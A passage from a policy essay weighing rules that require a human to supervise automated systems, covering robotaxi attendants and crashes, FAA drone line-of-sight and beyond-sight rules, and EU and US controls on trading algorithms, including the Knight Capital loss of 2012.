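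Studying interventions would be cheaper. A company could record each time an attendant took over and simulate what the car would have done otherwise. It should also count the takeovers that made matters worse. Simulations depend on assumptions about how other road users would have reacted, so regulators would want outsiders to check them. Still, a few million supervised miles might give a useful answer.

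### What a person on the spot did or could have done

On the evening of 18 March 2018, an Uber test car with a safety driver behind the wheel struck and killed Elaine Herzberg as she pushed a bicycle across a road in Tempe, Arizona. The NTSB found that the car's sensors had detected Herzberg 5.6 seconds before the impact, when the car was about 110 metres away and travelling at 44 miles per hour. The software classified her at different moments as a vehicle, a bicycle and an unknown object, and never predicted her path correctly.

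The driver was streaming a television programme on her phone. She had looked down for about a third of the trip and looked up about a second before the impact. The NTSB concluded that an attentive driver would probably have had time to avoid the crash or reduce its severity. It named her failure to watch the road as the probable cause and criticised Uber for supervising its drivers poorly. Uber had earlier cut the crew in each car from two people to one.

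Uber had also made the car more dependent on the driver. It switched off the Volvo's own emergency braking while Uber's software was driving, and it programmed a one-second pause before hard braking so that the car would not stop for false alarms. During that second, the driver was the only protection. In simulations Volvo ran later, its braking system avoided the collision in most cases. A rule requiring a person in the car can therefore do harm if the company treats that person as a substitute for automatic braking. The driver also took most of the blame. She pleaded guilty to endangerment in 2023, while prosecutors brought no charges against Uber.

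Nobody was aboard the Cruise robotaxi that hit a pedestrian in San Francisco on 2 October 2023. A human driver in another car hit her first, knocking her into the robotaxi's path, and fled. The robotaxi braked, hit her and stopped. According to the recall report that Cruise filed with NHTSA, the software then mistook the crash for a side impact and the car tried to pull over, dragging her about 20 feet.

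An attendant would very probably have prevented the dragging. Anyone in the driver's seat would have seen a woman land in front of the car, felt the impact, and needed only to keep a foot on the brake. Engineers Cruise hired reached much the same view, that an attentive human driver would have checked before driving on. A remote assistant would have had only a few seconds to connect, look and understand. But the Minnesota bill would not have helped, because the car had no passengers.

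Changing the software was also a cheaper remedy for the dragging. Cruise recalled 950 cars and updated them to stay put after a crash like this one. A regulator could go further and require any robotaxi that may have hit a person to stop and wait until a human has checked underneath. This advance limit applies even when nobody is aboard, but someone has to think of it beforehand, whereas an attendant can respond to a situation that no engineer foresaw.

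Tesla's summon feature lets an owner standing in a car park call the car with a phone app. The owner must keep the car in view and hold down a button, and releasing the button stops the car. In January 2025 NHTSA opened an investigation covering about 2.6 million Teslas after reports that summoned cars had hit posts and parked vehicles. The agency wrote that users had too little time to react, whether they relied on what they could see or on releasing the button.

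These owners were present and had a working control, and the cars were moving slowly. But a car at 5 miles per hour travels more than two metres in the second it takes someone to react, and an owner across the car park can't easily judge the gap between a bumper and a post. Someone inside the car with a brake pedal would do better. Where the person is therefore matters as much as whether they are watching, and a rule that only requires the car to stay in view may do little to prevent a collision once the car is within two metres of an obstacle.

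Attendants would be most reliably useful when a car is already stuck. In the San Francisco blackout of December 2025, an attendant in each stalled Waymo could have driven it out of the junction without waiting for remote assistance. Crash statistics don't measure this benefit. A retrieval crew could also move stuck cars, more slowly but for far less than the cost of a person in every car.

### What an attendant would cost

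The Minneapolis minimum wage was $15.57 an hour in March 2024 (Wonsley, 2024, *City Council stands with workers and closes Uber Lyft loophole*). At that rate, staffing one car around the clock would cost about $374 a day in wages, or $136,000 a year, before payroll taxes and breaks. Rogelberg counts about 4,000 Waymo cars nationwide, so staffing them all would cost the company about $545 million a year.

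If a robotaxi covers 10 miles for each hour in service, including waiting time, an attendant adds about $1.56 a mile. Waymo's cars have an injury crash roughly every 1.5 million miles, so even an attendant who prevented all of them would cost about $2.3 million per crash prevented. Most of those injuries are minor. Nearly half the crashes are front-to-rear collisions, and Teoh and colleagues found that Waymo's cars rarely run into the vehicle ahead. In most of these collisions, another driver probably hit the robotaxi from behind, which an attendant could do little to stop.

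The cost would be about $140 million for each crash that kills or seriously injures someone. The US Department of Transportation values preventing a death at roughly $13 million when it weighs the costs and benefits of safety rules. The calculation uses crash rates that Waymo publishes and an assumed speed, but neither is likely to be wrong by a factor of ten.

By the same arithmetic, attendants are much easier to justify in unproven cars. If a company's robotaxis caused serious crashes as often as human drivers do, at 0.21 per million miles, an attendant who prevented about 60% of them would be worth the wage, even if each crash counted as no more than one death. If the cars were worse than human drivers, an attendant could prevent a smaller share and still be worth the wage. This supports requiring an attendant until a company has a good record, and requiring one again if the record worsens.

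California has already required one company to put safety drivers back in its cars. After a driverless Pony.ai car hit a road sign in 2021, the state withdrew the company's permit and later let it return only on that condition. A blanket rule would treat Waymo, which has driven 271 million miles, the same as a new company.

An attendant's wage would add the most to each fare during quiet hours. It adds about $5 if the car carries three customers an hour, but more than $15 if the car carries one. A company would respond by withdrawing cars late at night and in outlying districts, where riders often have few alternatives.

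Attendants would also spend much of their time in cars with no customers. Waymo's cars drove 61.5 million miles in California, by the California State Assembly's count, but carried passengers for only 32.3 million of them. The rest included trips to collect people and to reposition cars. Cyclists' advocates in Washington testified about the congestion that empty trips cause (WABA, 2026). Attendants would reduce that congestion only if paying their wages led companies to cut those trips.

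People who can't drive could still ride in a robotaxi with an attendant, as they can in a taxi, but they would lose whatever saving came from having no driver. Some could also face discrimination from the attendant. Disability advocates told Minnesota legislators that driverless cars could spare disabled people discrimination by human rideshare drivers, according to BikeMN, a cycling group. But some passengers need help that a robotaxi can't give, such as getting along the pavement to its door. MPR News (2026) reported that David Stiggers, a bus driver and union leader, asked about this after a 15-inch snowfall. A company could help these passengers without staffing every car by offering an attendant to riders who request one.

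### The case for protecting drivers' jobs

More than 100,000 Minnesotans drive for a living, including couriers and truck drivers, according to a senator quoted in Axios' *Debate over driverless cars heats up at Minnesota's Capitol* (2026). Said Mohamed, who drives for Uber and Lyft in Minneapolis, told MPR News that many drivers had "invested their entire life in this industry". Council member Jamal Osman said that drivers spend their earnings locally, while money paid to Waymo goes to Silicon Valley.

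The argument for protecting drivers doesn't depend on crash rates. If robotaxis became perfectly safe, drivers would lose their work sooner. A relatively small group would lose a lot of income, while many riders would each save a little on fares. A city can reasonably make riders pay more for a time so that drivers don't bear the whole cost of the change.

An attendant rule would plainly keep people employed, because each robotaxi on the road would need a paid worker. A later council would also find it hard to divert the money to something else. But the worker would get a minimum-wage job watching software that almost never needs help, which is dull and which people do badly. Osman and Wonsley are defending drivers who chose their hours and did skilled work, and the rule would preserve the wage but little else about that job.

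Councillors in Portland, Oregon, considered caps on fleet size, per-mile charges and fees for retraining, and Councilor Mitch Green favoured heavy fees to retrain drivers who lose their jobs, according to OPB's *Portland moves to regulate robotaxis* (2026). A charge of 20 cents a mile would cost a company about an eighth as much as the attendant in the calculation above. The city could pay the proceeds to displaced drivers as income instead of funding retraining, which doesn't reliably lead to comparable work. A cap would slow the change and give drivers time to leave the trade.

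Minneapolis may not have the power to impose such a charge, and its drivers can't count on a payment that nobody has enacted. Until that changes, they can reasonably prefer the attendant rule, whatever its effect on safety.

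## The rule that a drone must stay in its pilot's sight

Since 2016, the US Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) has required somebody on the ground to be able to see each small drone for its whole flight, a rule like the one Minneapolis councillors wanted for robotaxis. In August 2025 the agency proposed separate rules for drones that fly out of sight. These would rely mostly on radio signals to keep the drones away from aircraft with people aboard.

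### What the pilot must be able to see

The existing rule, Part 107 of the federal aviation regulations, covers drones weighing less than 55 pounds. Each flight has a "remote pilot in command", who is directly responsible for it. Under eCFR's *Part 107* (2016), the pilot must be able to see the drone well enough to:

- know where it is;
- tell how high it is, how it is tilted and which way it is going;
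- check the surrounding air for other traffic and hazards;
- judge that it isn't endangering anyone's life or property.

The pilot may wear glasses or contact lenses, but seeing the drone through binoculars or a camera feed doesn't satisfy the rule. One person may fly only one drone at a time, generally no higher than 400 feet, and the drone must give way to every other aircraft.

The rule exists mainly to prevent collisions. Pilots of crewed aircraft have a general duty to watch for other traffic and avoid it. A drone has nobody aboard, so Part 107 requires a person on the ground to do this. The FAA's *There's More to VLOS Than Meets the Eye* tells drone pilots that their first priority must always be to avoid other aircraft, especially helicopters, and to protect people and property below.

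A pilot may use a visual observer, who watches the drone and the sky while the pilot looks at a screen or wears video goggles. The pilot must still be able to see the drone at any moment. Rupprecht Law's *Section 107.31 Visual line of sight aircraft operation* explains that a drone racer should be able to pull off the goggles and find the drone quickly. Using an observer doesn't extend how far the drone may fly, so a company that wants to post observers along a three-mile route needs a waiver.

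To get a waiver, an applicant describes the flight and explains why it would be safe, and the FAA may add conditions. The agency can waive the limit of one drone per person and the duty to give way. It can also waive the line-of-sight rule, but not for a company that carries other people's goods for payment. Delivery companies that fly beyond sight have therefore had to operate outside Part 107, usually by qualifying as air carriers and obtaining exemptions.

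Part 107 is a strict presence rule. A person who watches a live map and can land the drone with one button counts as present under the definition used so far, but would break Part 107 if the drone were behind a hill.

### How well people see drones and planes

A person with normal sight can make out detail about one-sixtieth of a degree across. A drone one foot wide looks that small at about 3,440 feet, or two-thirds of a mile. At that distance the pilot would see a dot and couldn't tell which way it was pointing, so the legal limit for a small drone is shorter.

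People often miss drones that are much closer. Researchers from Oklahoma State University and Embry-Riddle Aeronautical University had certificated pilots fly towards a runway with a common type of quadcopter nearby, at a safe vertical distance. The pilots failed to see it in 28 of 40 encounters, according to AviationPros' *Aircraft Pilots Approaching a Runway Usually Cannot Spot an Encroaching Drone* (2019). They saw it in 9 of the 18 encounters where it was moving, at an average of 1,593 feet, but in only 3 of the 22 where it was hovering, at an average of 647 feet. The 647-foot average comes from three sightings, too few to be reliable.

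Tower controllers did about as badly. In a study by Volpe (2019), a research centre of the US Department of Transportation, they detected a small drone near the airfield 19 times out of 72. When they saw it, they usually overestimated its height and misjudged its position, so a warning from them could have led a pilot to look in the wrong place.

Both studies tested people who weren't flying the drone. A drone pilot follows the drone from take-off and can use its reported position to find it again, so these results are weak evidence of how well pilots keep track of their own drones. But they suggest that a plane's crew is a poor backup if the drone pilot fails.

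A drone pilot's harder task is to spot an approaching plane and judge when it will arrive. In *Detecting and Assessing Collision Potential of Aircraft and Small Unmanned Aircraft Systems*, Vance, Wallace and colleagues (2017) asked observers on the ground to estimate how long an approaching aircraft would take to reach a drone, then compared the estimates with the recorded positions of the aircraft and the drone. The test reflects the real job well, since an observer who sees the plane but thinks it is ten seconds further away than it is may bring the drone down too late.

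How much time the observer has depends on the distance at which the plane becomes visible, D, the drone's distance from the observer in the plane's direction, d, and the plane's speed, v:

seconds available = (D − d) ÷ v

A light plane flying at 100 knots covers about 169 feet a second. The table assumes that the drone is hovering.

| Plane first seen at | Drone above the observer | Drone 2,000 feet out, towards the plane |
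|---|---|---|
| Half a mile | 16 seconds | 4 seconds |
| One mile | 31 seconds | 19 seconds |
| Two miles | 63 seconds | 51 seconds |

Suppose the pilot takes five seconds to decide and the drone descends at 10 feet a second. With 19 seconds' notice, the drone can drop about 140 feet, which should be enough to avoid the plane. If the pilot has only four seconds' notice, the plane arrives before the drone starts to descend.

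It is unclear which row of the table is realistic. A fuselage four feet wide would become visible head-on at about 2.6 miles, according to the acuity calculation used for the drone. The pilots in the runway study saw drones at a fifth to a half of the theoretical distance. If people on the ground do as well with planes, they would spot one at 0.5 to 1.2 miles. They might do better, because they can hear the engine and aren't busy flying a plane.

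The crew of the plane have less time. At 100 knots, a hovering drone seen at 647 feet is less than four seconds away, and a moving one seen at 1,593 feet is about nine. FAA guidance allows 12.5 seconds for a pilot to see an object, recognise the danger, decide what to do and turn the aircraft. At a landing speed of 65 knots, a crew who saw the moving drone at that distance would have about 14 seconds and might just avoid it.

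Eyesight therefore seems to work reasonably well when an attentive person on the ground is watching a nearby drone, and badly when a plane's crew must spot the drone. Part 107 assigns the duty to give way to the drone's pilot, who has the better chance of carrying it out.

### What Part 108 would change

The proposed Part 108 rules would allow routine flights beyond visual line of sight, at or below 400 feet and within areas the FAA has approved. Part 107 would still govern ordinary flights within sight. DLA Piper's *FAA proposes comprehensive BVLOS UAS regulatory framework* (2025) describes two kinds of approval. Permits would cover lower-risk work, such as delivery with drones of up to 55 pounds and farming with drones of up to 1,320 pounds. Operations with larger fleets or heavier and faster drones would need a certificate, which requires closer FAA review.

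Responsibility would move from an individual pilot to the operating company. According to the FAA's *BVLOS Fact Sheet*, an "operations supervisor" would be responsible for overall safety, while "flight coordinators" would oversee the drones and intervene when necessary. Neither would need a pilot's certificate. The FAA, quoted in DroneXL's *New FAA Drone Rules Part 108 Explained* (2025), says a certificate doesn't fit the highly automated flights it has in mind.

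The coordinator would have less control than a Part 107 pilot. Drone companies complained that coordinators would give only high-level commands through the automated system, according to DLA Piper (2025). A coordinator who saw a drone heading for a crane might be able to order it to land but be unable to steer it around the crane.

The FAA would decide case by case how many drones one coordinator may oversee. A sudden storm could leave a whole fleet needing help at once, as happened to robotaxis during the San Francisco blackout.

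Part 108 drones would rely mostly on electronic equipment to avoid collisions. Many crewed aircraft carry ADS-B Out, a transmitter that broadcasts their position about once a second. The drones would detect these broadcasts and avoid the aircraft automatically. FAA-approved data services would keep the drones apart from each other. General Aviation News (2025) reports that the drones would not broadcast ADS-B themselves, so they wouldn't appear on a pilot's ADS-B traffic display.

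Some crewed aircraft have no such transmitter, and some transmitters fail. Aircraft that aren't transmitting would lose the automatic right of way they now have over small drones.

| Crewed aircraft | Who would give way |
|---|---|
| Broadcasting its position | The drone |
| Silent, in controlled airspace around busy airports (Class B or C) | The drone |
| Silent, taking off from or landing at an airport or heliport | The drone |
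| Silent, over the most densely populated areas (Category 5) | The drone |
| Silent, anywhere else | The crewed aircraft |

The proposal may also make an exception in "shielded areas", which are close to structures such as power lines. The Aircraft Owners and Pilots Association (AOPA, 2025) reads the text as giving drones the right of way there even over aircraft that are broadcasting.

### Who should give way

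More than half of the roughly 3,100 public comments discussed the right of way, according to the FAA's *Normalizing Unmanned Aircraft Systems Beyond Visual Line of Sight Operations* (2026). AOPA mainly objects that the crew of an aircraft that doesn't broadcast its position would have to avoid drones they can hardly ever see. It cites a 2017 model that put the chance of detecting a hobby-sized drone well under 10% for planes flying at 60 to 160 knots.

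The evidence from the runway flights supports AOPA. Outside the listed exceptions, the drone wouldn't need equipment to detect the silent plane either. If neither can detect the other, the right-of-way rule mostly serves to determine who is at fault after a collision. A crop-duster pilot could be blamed for hitting a drone that almost nobody would have seen.

AOPA also argues that the right of way has long depended on which aircraft can manoeuvre more easily. Most drones can stop in the air or drop quickly, while a plane has to keep moving. The plane's pilot also couldn't easily tell where a Category 5 area ends, so the duty to give way could change mid-flight without the pilot knowing.

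The FAA would require drones in Class B and C airspace to detect aircraft that don't broadcast their position, because low-flying traffic is densest there. But most aircraft there must already broadcast. Aircraft that don't are more likely to be over farmland and lakes, where crop-dusters and seaplanes fly low and drones wouldn't have to detect them. Strict rules are justified near large airports because a collision there could kill far more people, but the lack of a detection requirement in rural areas is still unsafe.

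Drone operators reasonably object to the cost of detecting planes that don't broadcast their position. A drone can find these planes with radar, cameras or microphones, but the equipment adds weight, uses power and costs money. Some commenters told the FAA that it would be prohibitively expensive and that nobody had adequately proved its safety value. Many wanted all low-flying aircraft to broadcast their position instead. The FAA had considered requiring ADS-B Out, which does this, below 500 feet, but didn't propose it because of the burden on pilots.

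The technology exists in some form. Zipline, a delivery company, uses microphones on its drones to detect aircraft, and in 2023 the FAA allowed it to fly them beyond their pilots' sight without observers. A small roof-inspection firm may not be able to afford the same system.

A portable, battery-powered beacon on the crewed aircraft would be simpler. AOPA counts at least 17,000 American aircraft that have no electrical system and so can't carry standard ADS-B Out. If a beacon cost $1,000, the government could buy one for each of them for $17 million, not much more than the official value of preventing one death. Britain began subsidising such devices in 2020, and AOPA wants an American subsidy too.

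Beacons would work only if drones could receive their signals. AOPA points out that the signals would pass directly between aircraft, but the proposal doesn't explicitly require drones to carry a receiver. A company that relied on ground stations could miss the signals. In January 2026 the FAA was still asking the public whether suitable beacons were available and how soon manufacturers could supply them.

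The FAA should at least require a receiver on every drone and make drones give way to any crewed aircraft they detect. Until beacons are common, it could also require observers or better sensors where aircraft often fly without beacons. Some remote inspections would cost more, but the FAA would no longer ask pilots to avoid drones they can't see.

Better lights might help in the meantime, and Part 108 would require drones to have them. *Improving Airspace Awareness* (Martinez and MacDonald, 2025) tested different lights and flash patterns in virtual reality, but reports that no standard lighting system exists for making small drones easier to see.

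### A rule that is still under review

Congress told the FAA in 2024 to publish a proposal within four months and a final rule within 16 months after that. The proposal came almost 11 months late, on 7 August 2025. According to the Experimental Aircraft Association (EAA, 2025), a presidential order had set an earlier target of February 2026 for the final rule. The FAA also missed that target, after reopening comments on right of way and electronic beacons until 11 February.

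The final rule went to the White House's regulatory review office on 10 July 2026. *FAA Approaches December Deadline for Part 108 Rule* (Ryan, 2026) reports that the Government Accountability Office, Congress's auditor, identified gaps in the FAA's plans for preventing collisions between crewed and uncrewed aircraft. Congress's deadline for the rule passed on 7 December. *FAA Misses Congressional Deadline for Part 108 Rule* (Ryan, 2026) reports that the rule was still under review the next morning. Part 107 and its waivers therefore still apply, and the final text may set a different rule on who must yield.

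### Collisions in sight and out of sight

On 9 January 2025, a man launched a drone from the top of a car park in Santa Monica to look at the damage from the Palisades Fire. Federal prosecutors reported that he flew it more than 2,500 metres, lost sight of it and hit a firefighting plane with two crew aboard. The drone made a hole about three inches by six in the left wing. The crew landed safely, but the plane was out of service for several days while the fire was burning. The man pleaded guilty to unsafe operation of a drone.

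He had broken the line-of-sight rule and a temporary ban on drone flights near the fire, neither of which could physically stop him. Software that blocked the drone from entering the closed area could have. Four days after the collision, DJI, the largest drone maker, announced that it would replace its built-in no-fly zones in the United States with warnings that pilots can dismiss.

A similar collision happened near Staten Island in September 2017, when a hobby drone hit an Army Black Hawk helicopter. The drone's pilot was about 2.5 miles away, following it on a tablet. The NTSB blamed his decision to fly the drone beyond his sight, which left him unable to see and avoid the helicopter. He didn't know that the drone had hit anything until investigators contacted him.

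Neither drone had equipment to replace the pilot's eyes, so the collisions are strong evidence against flying out of sight without such equipment. They are weaker evidence against Part 108, which would require drones to avoid any aircraft broadcasting its position. A military helicopter would be harder for those drones to avoid, because military aircraft sometimes fly without broadcasting.

Keeping a drone nearby doesn't guarantee safety either. In August 2021, a police drone hovering near Toronto's Buttonville airport hit a Cessna that was coming in to land. Canadian investigators found that the drone's pilot was busy with other tasks and had left the lookout to an observer who wasn't trained for it. The plane was substantially damaged, but no one aboard was hurt. AOPA says it knows of drones, some with ground observers, that came within feet of crewed aircraft.

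Reports of near misses give only a rough idea of who causes the danger. *Seeing the Threat* (Loffi et al., 2016) cites an analysis of 921 incidents in which about 90% of the encounters with a known altitude happened above the 400-foot limit. Many of those drone pilots were probably breaking the rules. But crewed aircraft mostly fly above 400 feet, so their pilots would report more drones there even if most drones stayed lower. The FAA says most actual collisions have happened below 500 feet.

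Delivery drones have so far mostly hit things on the ground. On 1 October 2025, two Amazon drones, each weighing more than 50 pounds, struck the same crane boom in Tolleson, Arizona, within minutes of each other. Debris fell into two car parks but injured no one. A person watching the first drone might have stopped it in time. A supervisor who heard about the first crash could have prevented the second by grounding the fleet, even from an office in another state.

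A watching pilot would be too slow to prevent some other failures. In December 2024, two Amazon drones of the same model crashed at a test site in Oregon. Bloomberg reported that faulty sensor readings in the rain had led their software to treat them as already on the ground, so it cut the motors in mid-air. Better sensors or software could prevent that.

Zipline has the longest record of flying drones beyond the pilot's sight. In 2025 it announced that its drones had covered more than 100 million miles without a serious injury. This record would be unlikely if the true rate were above about three serious injuries per 100 million miles. But Zipline flew many of those miles in Rwanda and Ghana, where its drones meet fewer light aircraft than they would in much of the United States. The injury count also doesn't measure how often the drones came close to a plane.

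A fair comparison would need a crash rate for drones flown within sight. Part 107 requires a report only after a serious injury, a loss of consciousness or more than $500 of damage to someone else's property, and it doesn't require pilots to report flight hours. Part 108 operators would have to report flight hours, unplanned landings and losses of control. The FAA would then have much better data on flights out of sight than on the flights within sight it has allowed since 2016. It could start collecting flight hours from waiver holders now, before it settles the remaining arguments about safety.

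### What keeping drones in sight costs

The rule limits deliveries more than any other use of drones. A pilot who can see a drone for half a mile can serve less than one square mile from one spot. A drone with a range of six miles could serve 113 square miles, 144 times as much. Few customers live within half a mile of a shop and still need delivery by drone.

The limit of one drone per person also makes each delivery expensive. In an invented example, a pilot who costs $30 an hour and completes four deliveries in that time adds $7.50 in labour to each one. If one coordinator at the same wage oversees ten drones, each making four deliveries an hour, the labour cost falls to 75 cents a delivery. Spending on sensors, maintenance and data services would offset some of that saving.

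The rule's main drawback for inspections is that they take longer. A pilot who can see the drone up to half a mile away in each direction would need about 100 stops to inspect 100 miles of railway. If each stop took 20 minutes, including the drive to the next one, the job would take 33 hours. A drone flying the whole line at 30 miles an hour would need less than three and a half hours in the air, plus time to change batteries.

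Some of that loss affects safety too. Companies that can't send a drone along a power line may send a helicopter, which endangers the people aboard by flying low and slowly near wires. An estimate of Part 108's effect on safety should count both the drones it would add to the sky and any helicopter trips they would replace.

After an earthquake or flood, a drone could search past blocked roads while its pilot stayed on safe ground. *Beyond Line of Sight* (Badgi, 2026) lists emergency response, inspection and logistics among the activities that Part 108 could transform. The FAA already has a faster approval process for urgent flights, so the current rule hinders police and fire services less than it otherwise would. Helicopters and planes also fly low over disaster areas, as they did during the Los Angeles fires, so rescuers need a reliable way to keep drones clear of them.

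The industry tends to be vague about how much it loses under this rule. *Unlocking Routine BVLOS Operations*, from AUVSI, the main American trade association for uncrewed vehicles, argues that the "patchwork of waivers and exemptions" has allowed new uses but limited their growth. Luczak's *FAA, TSA Eye ‘Beyond Visual Line of Sight’ Drone Operations Rule* reports that the head of the Association of American Railroads sees "tremendous potential" in routine flights beyond sight. Both groups would benefit from looser rules. Judging by the area and labour involved, though, the losses still seem large for deliveries and long inspections, but small for a photographer filming one house.

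Removing the line-of-sight rule wouldn't produce all of these gains at once. Aviation Week's *Waypoint* reports that industry officials call Part 108 a starting point for commercial growth. Companies that already hold waivers fear the change would set them back, because the proposal would end new waivers for flying beyond sight and doesn't provide a clear way to move from the old system to the new one.

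### How Europe grades the risk

The European Union sorts drone flights by risk. In the "open" category, pilots must keep light drones in sight and below 120 metres, but need no permission for each operation. Flights beyond the pilot's sight normally fall into the "specific" category, where the operator must assess the danger to people below and to other aircraft, and provide stronger evidence of safety as either danger rises. The riskiest flights, such as those carrying passengers, fall into the "certified" category, which has requirements closer to those for crewed aircraft.

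One standard European scenario keeps a human lookout but lets the drone fly out of sight. Over a controlled area of sparsely populated ground, the drone may follow a programmed route up to one kilometre from its pilot, or two kilometres if observers scan the sky for aircraft. The observers can concentrate on that while the drone's instruments track its position.

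## Trading algorithms that someone must be watching

A trading algorithm can send tens of thousands of orders to a stock exchange in half a minute, about the time a drone pilot has to get out of the path of a light plane seen a mile away. Even so, European law requires a trader and an independent risk controller to watch the algorithm whenever it trades, while American law relies mostly on automatic limits. Expensive errors at Knight Capital in 2012 and Citigroup in 2022 give some evidence of what each approach can do at that speed.

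### How the European layers fit together

EU law defines algorithmic trading as trading in which a computer automatically determines some part of an order, such as its timing, price or size, with limited or no human intervention. If a pension fund wants to sell a million shares, for example, its broker's software might sell a few hundred at a time through the day to avoid pushing the price down. Other algorithms also choose what to buy and sell.

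Since January 2018, Commission Delegated Regulation 2017/589 has set out how firms must control trading algorithms. Britain kept the rules when it left the EU. The rules require several layers of control, only some of which depend on a person being present while the algorithm trades.

| Layer | What it does | Person needed while the algorithm trades? |
|---|---|---|
| Limits before launch (Article 8) | Caps the value and number of orders, the size of positions and the number of exchanges | No |
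| Checks on each order (Article 15) | Block orders with an unusual price, value or volume, and stop floods of messages | No |
| Throttle (Article 15) | Disables a strategy after a set number of executions | Only to restart it |
| Real-time monitoring (Article 16) | Produces alerts for staff, who must respond | Yes |
| Kill function (Article 12) | Cancels orders that haven't yet traded | Usually, to decide to use it |

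Under Article 16's presence rule, the trader in charge of an algorithm and an independent risk function must both monitor it in real time for signs of disorderly trading while the firm is sending orders. The monitoring software must produce an alert within five seconds of a problem, but staff only have to respond "in a timely manner". Under the article's reachability rule, regulators and exchanges must be able to contact the monitoring staff at all times, and the firm must test its contact procedures, including those for use outside trading hours.

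The kill function lets those staff stop the orders. ESMA's *Kill functionality* (2017), an answer from the European Securities and Markets Authority, explains that a firm can combine switches and procedures instead of using a single button, as long as one decision can withdraw every order immediately. The function can't reverse completed trades. A faulty algorithm may also keep sending new orders, so Article 14 requires separate arrangements for shutting the algorithm down.

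The firm's software checks each order against limits set in advance and blocks any order that breaches one before it reaches the exchange, whether or not anyone is watching. The firm may send a blocked order only in exceptional circumstances, after its risk managers have checked the trade and a designated person has authorised it.

The throttle, by contrast, stops a strategy automatically and requires a person only to restart it. Suppose a strategy buys $5,000 of shares each time a price dips, and the firm sets the throttle at 200 executions. A faulty strategy can then buy at most $1 million of shares before it stops, even if nobody is watching. It stays off until a designated member of staff re-enables it. If that person is slow to return, the firm usually loses only some trading.

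A throttle has weaknesses too. It counts executions regardless of size, so it wouldn't catch one enormous order. It might also stop a strategy halfway through buying shares in one market and selling them in another, leaving the firm exposed to price changes until someone intervenes. The person who restarts the strategy may not have found out why it stopped.

### ESMA's guidance on human approval

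Some firms make a trader authorise orders before they go to the exchange. The rules on algorithmic trading still apply in this case, according to ESMA's *Supervisory Briefing on Algorithmic Trading in the EU* (2026), because a computer has determined part of the order. They don't apply if the software only points out an opportunity and a person then determines every detail of the order. The briefing isn't binding, but it sets out how ESMA expects national regulators to supervise firms.

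ESMA's reading seems right. A trader who approves 300 orders sees their prices and quantities but can't easily check the calculation behind each one. If approval were enough to exempt orders from the rules, a firm could drop its automatic limits and have a busy trader approve hundreds of orders a day instead.

The briefing also covers which limits a trader can override. Firms must have "hard blocks", which stop an order outright. A trader may not get around one by changing its settings, splitting the order into smaller pieces or getting a colleague's consent. ESMA also strongly recommends "soft blocks", which take effect at a lower threshold and show a warning that the trader may dismiss. It suggests requiring the trader to do something active first, such as retyping the order details.

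Firms must apply size limits to the whole order as well as to the slices an algorithm splits it into. ESMA also expects a running check that the slices don't add up to more than the original order. Without that check, which Knight's router lacked, a faulty algorithm could keep selling in a loop.

ESMA does not count the head of a trading desk as an independent monitor of the traders on it, and says an IT department normally lacks the authority to challenge a trader. The briefing also covers firms that use machine learning, including generative AI, to produce trading signals. Conventional algorithms often act on those signals with no human intervention, so ESMA asks firms to consider the full range of possible signals when they set their limits.

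The briefing followed a 2024 review that ESMA and national regulators carried out because of the crash Citigroup's error had set off two years earlier. They found that most firms had automatic limits, but that firms set and managed them differently and their practices were "not always robust".

### The American market access rule

In November 2010, the US Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC) adopted its market access rule for brokers with direct access to exchanges. These brokers must have controls reasonably designed to prevent duplicate orders, orders with a mistaken price or size, and orders that exceed preset credit or capital limits. They must review the controls regularly, and their chief executives must certify each year that the controls comply with the rule.

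The rule requires surveillance staff to receive immediate reports of completed trades, but it doesn't require a trader to watch each algorithm as it runs. The American futures regulator came closer to the European approach in 2015, when it proposed requiring qualified staff to monitor algorithmic trading continuously, but it withdrew the proposal in 2020.

The American rule therefore mainly requires brokers to set limits in advance. A broker can't satisfy it by having somebody watch a screen that isn't connected to the controls that stop orders, which is the mistake Knight made.

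### Knight Capital, 1 August 2012

Knight was a large American broker whose trades made up about a tenth of trading in listed US shares. The SEC's *In the Matter of Knight Capital Americas LLC* (2013) describes how Knight lost more than $460 million in one morning.

Knight had been preparing its order router for a New York Stock Exchange programme that began that day. The router split customers' orders into smaller ones and sent them to exchanges. In the days before, a technician copied new code onto the router's eight servers but missed one. No second technician checked the work, and Knight had no written procedure requiring such a check.

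The eighth server still held old code called Power Peg, which Knight had stopped using in 2003. Power Peg originally counted the shares it traded and stopped when it had filled the customer's order. In 2005 Knight moved that counting function elsewhere and didn't test Power Peg again. The new code reused the setting that had switched Power Peg on. Any order with that setting would therefore start Power Peg on the eighth server, where it would keep trading after filling the order.

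Between 8:01 a.m. and the market's opening at 9:30, an internal system sent Knight's staff 97 emails about an error labeled "Power Peg disabled". Knight hadn't designed the messages as alerts, and its staff generally didn't read them.

After the market opened, seven servers worked correctly, but the eighth turned 212 customer orders into about 4 million trades in 154 stocks over roughly 45 minutes. Knight ended up with about $3.5 billion of shares it hadn't meant to buy. It had also sold about $3.15 billion of shares it didn't own and would have to buy back.

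Knight did have people watching, and senior staff saw a large position building up at the open in an account that held unmatched trades. The account had a $2 million limit, but exceeding it didn't stop any orders. The monitoring screen showed no limits, gave no automatic alerts and fell behind when trading was heavy. The account also collected positions from several sources, so staff couldn't quickly tell where this one was coming from.

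Knight's technologists then looked for the fault while the router went on trading. In one attempt to fix it, they removed the new code from the seven servers that had been working correctly, which caused those servers to run Power Peg as well. The term e in the robotaxi calculation stood for this risk.

Another person who read and understood the first email would have had almost an hour and a half to disconnect the server before the market opened and any harm was done. But Knight didn't need a permanent watcher for this. The SEC concluded that either a simple double-check of the installation or a procedure that made the emails part of Knight's monitoring could have prevented the disaster. The European rules require a review like this double-check before any material change to a trading system.

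More people would probably have made less difference after the open, because the people already there could see that something was wrong but had no guidance on when to disconnect a malfunctioning system. The router also handled at least 1% of trading in listed US shares, including customers' orders, and disconnecting it would have stopped that trading too. If someone had disconnected it after five minutes, Knight would have lost about $51 million, assuming losses grew at a steady rate.

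An automatic limit could have stopped the router much sooner. Knight's unwanted positions grew by about $2.5 million a second on average, so they would have passed the account's $2 million limit in less than a second. A limit that tight might have interrupted ordinary business too often, but even a $100 million limit would have stopped the router after about 40 seconds, at a loss of roughly $7 million on the same assumption. The running check that ESMA now expects would have stopped it even earlier, as soon as the first customer order was filled.

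Knight had a warning in October 2011, when it lost nearly $7.5 million because one of its trading desks mistakenly used test data to generate live prices. It changed that system without considering broadly whether its other systems could send mistaken orders. After the 2012 disaster, the SEC (2013) announced that Knight would pay a $12 million penalty in the first enforcement action under the market access rule.

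### Citigroup, 2 May 2022

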